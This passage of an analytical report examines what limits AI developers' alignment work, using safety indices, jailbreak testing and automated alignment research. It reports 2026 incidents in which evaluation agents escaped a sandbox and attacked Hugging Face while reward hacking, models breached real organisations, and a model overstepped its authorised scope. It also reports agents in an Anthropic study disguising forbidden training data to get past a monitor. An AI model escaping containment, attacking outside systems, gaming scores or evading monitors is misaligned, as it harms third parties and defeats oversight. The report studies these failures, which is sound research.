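Z.ai's results are better in roughly the areas those people cover. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on the model across several kinds of task, and none succeeded. Automated attacks adapted to each model took more attempts to break GLM-5.2 than to break other open-weight models, but fewer than to break closed American models. GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious cybersecurity requests, even under a jailbreak.

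In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the 10 tasks that involved building working exploits but had no openly malicious framing. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did. CAISI left the American companies' filters on for these tests and ran GLM-5.2 without any, so the gap partly reflects filters. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals, which gives an open-weight developer less reason to spend effort on them.

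Ten people seem to be enough for real progress on a well-understood problem, but this doesn't show that ten people could deal with a model that hides its intentions. Z.ai could afford a team of that size. Investors valued it at $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and at about $65 billion by July, although its 2025 revenue was only $105 million. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it monitors internal use of its models and has risk rules covering scheming, but it commissioned no outside testing before release.

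The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting exploit development and offensive cyber operations. GLM-5.2's safeguards also don't prevent exploit development. The assessment did not test Kimi K3 for misalignment.

Alibaba has published only four alignment papers, but that is more than the other Chinese developers in the index. The index's reviewers credited it with being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. They also thought it had properly handled an incident in which one of its agents acted without permission.

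Chinese developers disclose so little about safety that their record is hard to assess. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the 857 models, or 3.6%, that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Only nine models had results available by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The percentage makes disclosure look rarer than it is, because SemiAnalysis did not count a flagship model's result towards its smaller versions. A company that published thorough tests of one model and released it in ten sizes would score 10%. SemiAnalysis gave no American figure, and it warned that companies may test without publishing.

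Some of the companies' silence is involuntary. Z.ai published a list of software vulnerabilities that one of its models had found, then took it down and said that future findings would go through state databases (Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*).

### Meta and what money could buy

In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. It then recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others, reportedly offering some of them more than $100 million over several years. The unit released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, within ten months of the Scale AI deal.

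There is much less evidence that Meta bought alignment expertise. McAleese's 2025 count included five full-time equivalents at Meta. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, Meta listed a team for "Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment" and another for AI security, but gave no staff numbers. The institute counted five technical safety papers from Meta in 2024, one in 2025 and three in the first five months of 2026. Output may be recovering, but three papers are too few to establish a trend.

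Meta quickly expanded its testing. It told the institute that Apollo Research had tested its model for deceptive alignment, loss of control and awareness of being evaluated, and that Irregular, a security company, had tested the model's cyber abilities. A third tester, Scale AI, checked how well the model resisted harmful requests, but Meta owns nearly half of Scale AI, so that test was hardly independent. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the index.

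Meta weakened what it promises to do if a test goes badly. Its new framework added loss of control as a risk, but it replaced "Stop" at the critical level with "Develop with Mitigations" and "Do not release" at the high level with "Deploy with mitigations". These changes give the company more room to continue developing or deploying a model after outside testers find a problem.

The Meta case doesn't settle whether money can buy alignment expertise quickly. As far as outsiders can tell, Meta spent the money on capability, and there is no public evidence that it made alignment researchers the same kind of offers. If it had offered them $100 million and been refused, that would be strong evidence of scarcity or distrust.

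### What the AI Safety Index scores

The Future of Life Institute's index is the most convenient way to compare all these companies. Seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators within a domain. The overall score, from 0 to 4.3, is the average of the domain scores.

The table lists those scores alongside the institute's count of technical safety papers from 2023 to May 2026 and the available staff figures. McAleese estimated all the staff figures except Z.ai's, which comes from the company itself.

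| Developer | Overall score | Grade for current harms | Safety papers | Technical safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | 46 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 28 | 15 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 40 | 30 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D- | 9 | 5 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C- | 0 | More than 10 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C- | 4 | Unknown |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 0 | Unknown |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D- | 0 | Unknown |
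| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 0 | Unknown |

Companies with more safety staff seem to score better, partly because the indicators include published safety research, support for outside researchers, a published safety framework and answers to the institute's own survey. A company with many safety researchers will produce more of these even if its models behave no better than anyone else's.

Only the current harms domain, which makes up a sixth of the overall score, is mainly about how models and products behave in practice. Its grade covers watermarking, privacy and military contracts as well as benchmark results. Z.ai and Alibaba score higher than Meta in this domain, although Meta has a higher overall score and has published more research than either. Part of Meta's low grade comes from a $375 million jury finding over children's safety, which has little to do with how well Meta aligned its latest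 model.

A company can publish an excellent account of a badly aligned model, or say nothing about a well aligned one. The institute accepts that it can't always tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume official reports are truthful. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

The index is better evidence about developers' willingness than about their expertise, because a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy costs little and needs no alignment expertise. xAI answered the survey for every earlier edition but not this one. Mistral, which came last, has published no framework, and the reviewers said its leaders play down or dismiss the most serious risks. Hiring an alignment researcher would not by itself change either company's attitude.

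No company, including the leaders, scored above D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". If the company with the most safety papers has no adequate plan, a company that lags behind would not get one by copying its staffing.

### The 2026 failures at OpenAI and Anthropic

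In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their sandbox, an environment meant to cut them off from the internet, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated the incident and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. According to Colville, OpenAI identified reward hacking as a primary cause.

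Two weeks after the attack, Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The evaluations had a faulty set-up. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

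We can tell whether a failure was one of alignment, containment or both by asking what would have prevented it. Containment means keeping a system from affecting the outside world even if it misbehaves. Containment failed in the attack on Hugging Face, because a properly sealed environment would have prevented it. Alignment also failed, because nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and well-aligned agents would have left it alone even after finding a way out.

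The Anthropic breaches look more like containment failures. If a model is told to attack a practice target but the set-up directs it to a real company, even a well-aligned model may attack in good faith. Under DeepMind's scheme, that would be a mistake. It would be misalignment if the model realized the target was real and carried on, and the public summaries don't make clear whether that happened in each case.

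GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest alignment failure of the three. It is also in one sense a success, because OpenAI's own tests found the problem before release and the company gave up a product launch over it. There was no report of a containment failure behind that decision.

Together, the Hugging Face attack and the Astra tests are good evidence that the limits of alignment techniques hold back every developer. Companies with many specialists, far more compute than most laggards and a strong commercial interest in obedient agents still couldn't keep their models within bounds. Chinese developers report milder versions of the same problem. Colville found that their technical papers describe agents exploiting network access that their sandboxes allowed, and in some cases crashing internal systems. Alibaba's Qwen team concluded in June that reward hacking is "not a bug that can be patched" but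 an inevitable result of optimising hard for an imperfect goal.

The faulty set-up at Anthropic is a different matter, because isolating a test network is ordinary security engineering with well-known methods. Expertise in alignment does not guarantee competence in containment, and a developer that lags in alignment but has good security engineers could do better at containment than a leading developer that is rushing.

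### How the cases fit the four constraints

| Developer | Constraint the evidence favours | Main reason | What would change this view |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Willingness | Cheap, known precautions left unused, repeatedly | Senior alignment posts it had tried and failed to fill |
| DeepSeek | Willingness in 2025; unclear since | Weak refusals despite strong engineers, then fast improvement | Staff or compute figures |
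| Z.ai | Unclear | A small team made progress on the problems it worked on | A test for misalignment |
| Meta | Willingness | Vast spending on researchers, little visible on alignment | Large offers that alignment researchers had turned down |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Techniques | Serious failures despite many specialists | A known fix that both had neglected |

No case in the table clearly shows a shortage of people to do alignment work. This counts against the strongest form of the claim about expertise, that lagging developers want to align their models but can't find anyone to do it. None of the developers in the table has publicly said it is in that position.

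The failures that reporters and government testers can see from outside are mostly crude, such as a chatbot praising Hitler or a model answering dangerous questions. Fixing those takes attention more than experience. Experienced researchers should matter most for subtle failures, such as a model that behaves well only when it notices a test, but hardly anyone outside these companies can look for those. The public record would therefore make expertise seem less important than it is, even if expertise were the main thing less careful developers lacked.

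Willingness and expertise also tend to occur together. Anthropic has a lot of both, and xAI seems to have little of either, so comparing them can't show which matters more. We would learn more from a company where one changed and the other did not. The closest examples are OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had expertise but lacked support, and Hendrycks's advisory role at xAI. In both cases, access to experts was not enough, but two cases are very weak evidence.

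### Why leaders' failures are easier to see

Companies with more safety staff find and publish more of their own failures, which could make them look much worse than careless companies that have just as many. As a hypothetical example, suppose a careful company and a careless one each have 20 serious incidents in a year. If the careful company notices 16 and publishes them all, while the careless one notices five and publishes one, the public hears of 16 incidents at the first company and one at the second.

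This doesn't explain away the attack on Hugging Face, because the victim made it public. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. A similar attack by a laggard's agents would also have had a victim who could disclose it, though the victim might never have learned whose agents they were.

Another reason for caution is that lagging developers may have had fewer escapes simply because their agents are less able to escape. An agent can break into another company only if it is good enough at hacking. On a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the best American models got to step 28.5. If that is the reason, escapes will become more common as the lagging developers' models improve, whatever happens to their alignment teams.

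The obvious remedy is to test every developer's models in the same way. Fangcun's 34 evaluations needed only DeepSeek's public service, so an outside group could run them on Claude, GPT, Grok and Muse in the same month. If the less careful developers' models sabotaged shutdown no more often than the leaders' models did, it would be hard to argue that the leaders' extra specialists had made much difference to that behaviour.

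## Whether AI systems can replace scarce alignment researchers

A developer without alignment staff might not need to hire many if AI systems could do the work, and they can already do part of it. In 2026, AI agents found fixes for ten known alignment failures in small models, and each fix cost about as much as a day of a researcher's time. But those agents had tests that showed whether a fix had worked. Agents that had to judge what counted as a good answer did badly. The shortage may therefore shift from people who can run experiments to computing power, access to strong models, and people who can check the results.

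### How an automated researcher works

The most detailed example is an Anthropic study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. People first choose a failure, such as flattery, and several published tests for it. They read about 25 questions from each test and 25 of a model's answers to make sure it measures what it should. AI agents then take over:

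1. Four agents search the published research and write a shared survey of methods.
2. Five other agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, read the survey and the results so far. Each chooses a method and describes it in a short paper, which it can't change after seeing the result.
3. A monitoring model reads the code and rejects any method that trains on test data or copies a stronger model's answers.
4. The agent's program trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
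5. A separate program scores the trained model on test questions that the agents never see.
6. The agent posts its score and code where the other four can read them, then starts again.

This continues for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop improving. People then check the best method and can develop it further.

Anthropic had supported two similar experiments earlier in the year. In March, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) released the code for an agent, described in *A3*, that retrained models to reduce flattery, political bias and one kind of jailbreak. In April, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the harder problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, which imitates people supervising a system more capable than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it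 does as well as it would if trained on correct answers. According to a third-party summary, *Autonomous Claude Researchers Unlock Near-Full Model Potential in Lab*, human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and nine agents reached 0.97 in five more days for about $18,000.

### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues tested their agents on flattery, deception, hallucination, power seeking, reward hacking, social bias, privacy violations, overconfidence, jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material a model reads). The last two involve an attacker, so they would count as misuse under DeepMind's scheme. The target models had roughly two to seven billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models have.

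The score for each test is the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closes:

closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean over three to five tests, which penalises methods with uneven results. A method that closes 40% of the gap on each of three tests scores 40%, while one that closes 90% on two tests and nothing on the third scores zero, although its ordinary average is 60%.

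For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents did not know about. The fixes worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly all of them still worked when tested with Petri, the auditing tool described earlier.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%.

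Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could learn from every failed attempt while the researchers had one try with no revisions. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150, and some of those must have scored well partly by luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability, which mostly shows how hard it is to get a training method right the first time. A fairer comparison would give the researchers 48 hours, the code and the scoreboard, and would include people from leading companies, who may have better ideas.

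Even so, the difference in cost is large. Five agents running for 48 hours would cost $960, at about $4 per agent-hour in model fees. One researcher working for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour costs $1,200. Training 150 versions of a small model for half an hour each would add about $190 at the $2.50 per processor-hour assumed earlier for Amazon's recipe, and scoring them would add more.

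The fixes may have made the models less useful. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them. The study's check on general ability is too coarse to reject a method for a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of these drops could be chance, but a drop in all ten probably isn't, and a company might refuse to accept an alignment tax of that size. Chen and colleagues write that the methods "largely" preserve general capability, but they leave out that qualifier in the results section of a blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

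In a separate trial with a model closer to a real product, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. The data that produced this score had about 2,400 examples. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was working towards the same audit used for the final score. The result therefore doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace the rest of Anthropic's alignment training.

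### What the agents took from published research

The agents mostly adapted existing ideas. For flattery, 98% of their methods built on one published approach, and for power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a run on flattery, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, but removing internet access made no detectable difference. They ran each version once, so these results are only suggestive.

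Five AI agents working in parallel can try about 150 methods in two days and keep the best. This could help a lagging developer adapt a published recipe to its own model, which usually takes experience. When experiments are cheap to run and the scores are reliable, trial and error can replace some tacit knowledge.

Starting from a human idea didn't help the agents either. They did about as well in 30 runs that began with an idea from one of the researchers as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. But both groups read the same survey of human research, and Chen and colleagues had already decided which failures to study and which tests to use, so the comparison shows only that the agents didn't need someone to choose their starting point.

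### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents no such tests in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions from two unpublished conference papers, gave an agent six days and $3,000 in model fees to answer each one, and asked researchers who wrote the original papers to grade the results. One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was close to alignment: it concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about detecting when data have changed too much for a model to be reliable.

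The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers, and their reading of earlier research impressed the human authors. Yet both papers got clear rejections, with scores of two and one out of six. The main agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the model that had beaten the 28 researchers in Anthropic's study.

The agents' initial ideas were similar to the authors' own, but they gave up on the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and it finished with almost two-thirds of its budget unspent. An AI reviewer repeatedly told the agents that their papers were not good enough, often for the same reasons that the human experts later gave. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

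In these cases the agents lacked research taste, which employers also struggle to find in people. A senior researcher would have told a junior colleague to run a larger experiment. If agents need the same advice, they could increase demand for mentors instead of reducing it.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But the faults were not subtle, and a run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions repeated nearly all of them. Before the experiment, twelve of the study's collaborators estimated the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and their median estimate was 30%. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

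### Errors that nobody notices

The rejected papers were easy to recognise as bad, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which Geoffrey Irving co-wrote, is about flawed work that looks sound. If agents fail to find a way to align the next model, the developer knows it has a problem, but if they produce a convincing argument with a hidden mistake, the developer may release the model believing it is safe. This could happen even if the agents were not trying to deceive anyone.

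Human researchers make mistakes too, but the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the argument gives four reasons to expect worse from agents. Training and selection remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. Agents' mistakes may not resemble the human mistakes that reviewers have learned to look for. Some of their arguments may be too difficult for people to evaluate. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistake, so agreement among five agents is less reassuring than agreement among five people.

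Anthropic's agents showed a mild form of the first problem. The study's monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Other agents disguised forbidden training data so that the reviewing model would approve it. The rate was low, and none of the flagged attempts became a winning method. But the monitor was another Claude model, so it may share some of the agents' blind spots, and Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

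The study was safer than most alignment research would be, because the tests existed beforehand. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would score well in such a loop. Rare or newly discovered failures have no benchmark, so someone first has to notice them and work out how to measure them.

### How much research Claude leads at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development is automated, on a scale from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of the work had reached AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, the level at which AI does large parts of a task under close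 direction, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic produced these ratings itself from Slack messages and other internal records, and it has a commercial interest in seeming to be ahead. AI leading 26% of the work also does not mean that research goes 26% faster. Earlier in the year, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guessed, with low confidence, that AI made Anthropic's staff work about 1.55 times as fast, well short of the fourfold gain in the title.

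The index covers all AI research, so the share of alignment research that Claude leads could be higher or lower. The compute figures mentioned earlier are weak evidence that it is higher, since safety's share of compute was about twice as high for research that AI carried out as for AI research overall. Safety work may be easier to hand over to agents, or Anthropic may have tried harder to hand it over. The data cover only one week at one company, so neither explanation is well supported.

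### What a lagging developer would still need

The people who run these agents already see the constraint on alignment research shifting. In April, Wen and colleagues, who include Jan Leike, wrote that alignment progress at the time was "bottlenecked by human researchers", with far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Two years earlier, at OpenAI, Leike had complained about a lack of compute. If agents supplied the labour, compute could become the constraint again. In the earlier substitution example, agents might give the laggard the equivalent of 1,000 researchers instead of ten. At an elasticity of 0.5, doubling its compute would then add 83% to its progress and doubling its researchers only 5%, the reverse of the original result.

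Some alignment experiments take only half an hour on one processor, but many need much more compute. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only after an agent has worked for days, and a researcher may need many such runs to see a rare one. A developer could have enough compute for 150 attempts at fixing flattery in a small model, but perhaps only three at fixing sabotage in its largest. It matters much more who chooses the experiments when so few can be run.

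Access to a strong model may be harder to get than compute. Chen and colleagues have released their code and tests, so a lagging developer can copy their setup and rent the model that runs it. But the developer's competitors own the best models and can refuse to sell access. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, which would rule out DeepSeek and Z.ai.

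The developer also needs people to check the AI systems' work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the constraint inside Anthropic as Claude writes more of its code. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the steps that aren't sped up limit how much a process gains from speeding up the others. If checking takes 20% of the time in a research project and agents make everything else ten times faster, the project takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 28% as long, or about 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast agents couldn't make it more than five times faster. Skipping the checks would cut the time from 28% to 8% of the original, so automation makes it more tempting to skip them.

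Anthropic has automated much of its monitoring too. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August. Mint reports that a monitor examined every action and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people look at about 50 of them. Both systems are designed to catch agents that misbehave, not honest mistakes in alignment experiments. Finding those mistakes still takes someone who understands the experiment.

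### Whether open-weight models are good enough

A developer that couldn't rent a leading model could run an open-weight one. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate used Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out in April, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier.

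The four-month figure may understate the gap. It measures how long ago closed models reached open models' current level, not how long open models will take to reach today's frontier. The average gap was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found a similar pattern on a different index. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model was already nine points ahead of it.

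Even a much older model may be good enough to fix known failures. Chen and colleagues put Opus 4.8 at 158 on Epoch's index and Sonnet 5 at 156. Open-weight models should reach those levels within months if they keep improving at their recent rate, and the fixes for flattery will still be useful then.

However, general capability may not carry over to alignment research. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months on a visual reasoning test, both longer than the overall estimate. Nobody seems to have measured the lag in alignment research. It could be longer still, because Kirgis's agents failed at judgement and persistence, which benchmarks measure poorly. It could be shorter, because the Anthropic loop depends mainly on coding and reading papers, which open-weight models do well.

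### Who would gain

Automation could spread expertise to any developer that can rent or download a good model. Chen and colleagues' agents found working methods without a senior researcher's guidance, and the tests used for known failures are public. A team of ordinary machine learning engineers could probably use the same loop to make a model less sycophantic or less willing to deceive, but it would have to accept the side effects or fund better checks on general ability.

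Automation could also widen the leading companies' advantage. They can use their newest models before anyone else, run more experiments, and ask experienced staff which results to believe. If one expert can direct 50 agents, a company with 40 experts gains the equivalent of 2,000 assistants. A company without experts could still use agents to produce papers, but nobody there could judge them. The few people with good judgement would become more valuable, and leading companies could afford to pay them more.

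The first outcome seems likelier for failures that already have good tests, and the second for failures that don't. The balance between them depends on how much of alignment is the first kind of problem, which Kirgis's and Chen's studies can't tell us. Better evidence is within reach:

| What to measure | If expertise is spreading | If the lead is widening |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's loop, run with open-weight and closed agents | Fixes of similar quality | Much better fixes from closed agents |
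| Newcomers and veterans checking agents' research that contains planted errors | Newcomers find nearly as many errors | Veterans find far more |
| Agents' answers to unpublished alignment questions | Acceptable papers without expert direction | Acceptable papers only with it |
| The same alignment tests on every developer's models, every few months | Laggards catch up | Laggards fall further behind |

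Outsiders could run all four, and the first would take few resources because the code is public. Only the companies can show how much their internal models help them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to measure this, including whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. But CSET's *When AI Builds AI* points out that the current evidence comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release.

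The last row of the table is ambiguous. A lagging company might fall further behind because agents can't help it or because it never used them. Its records of what it had tried would show which explanation is right.
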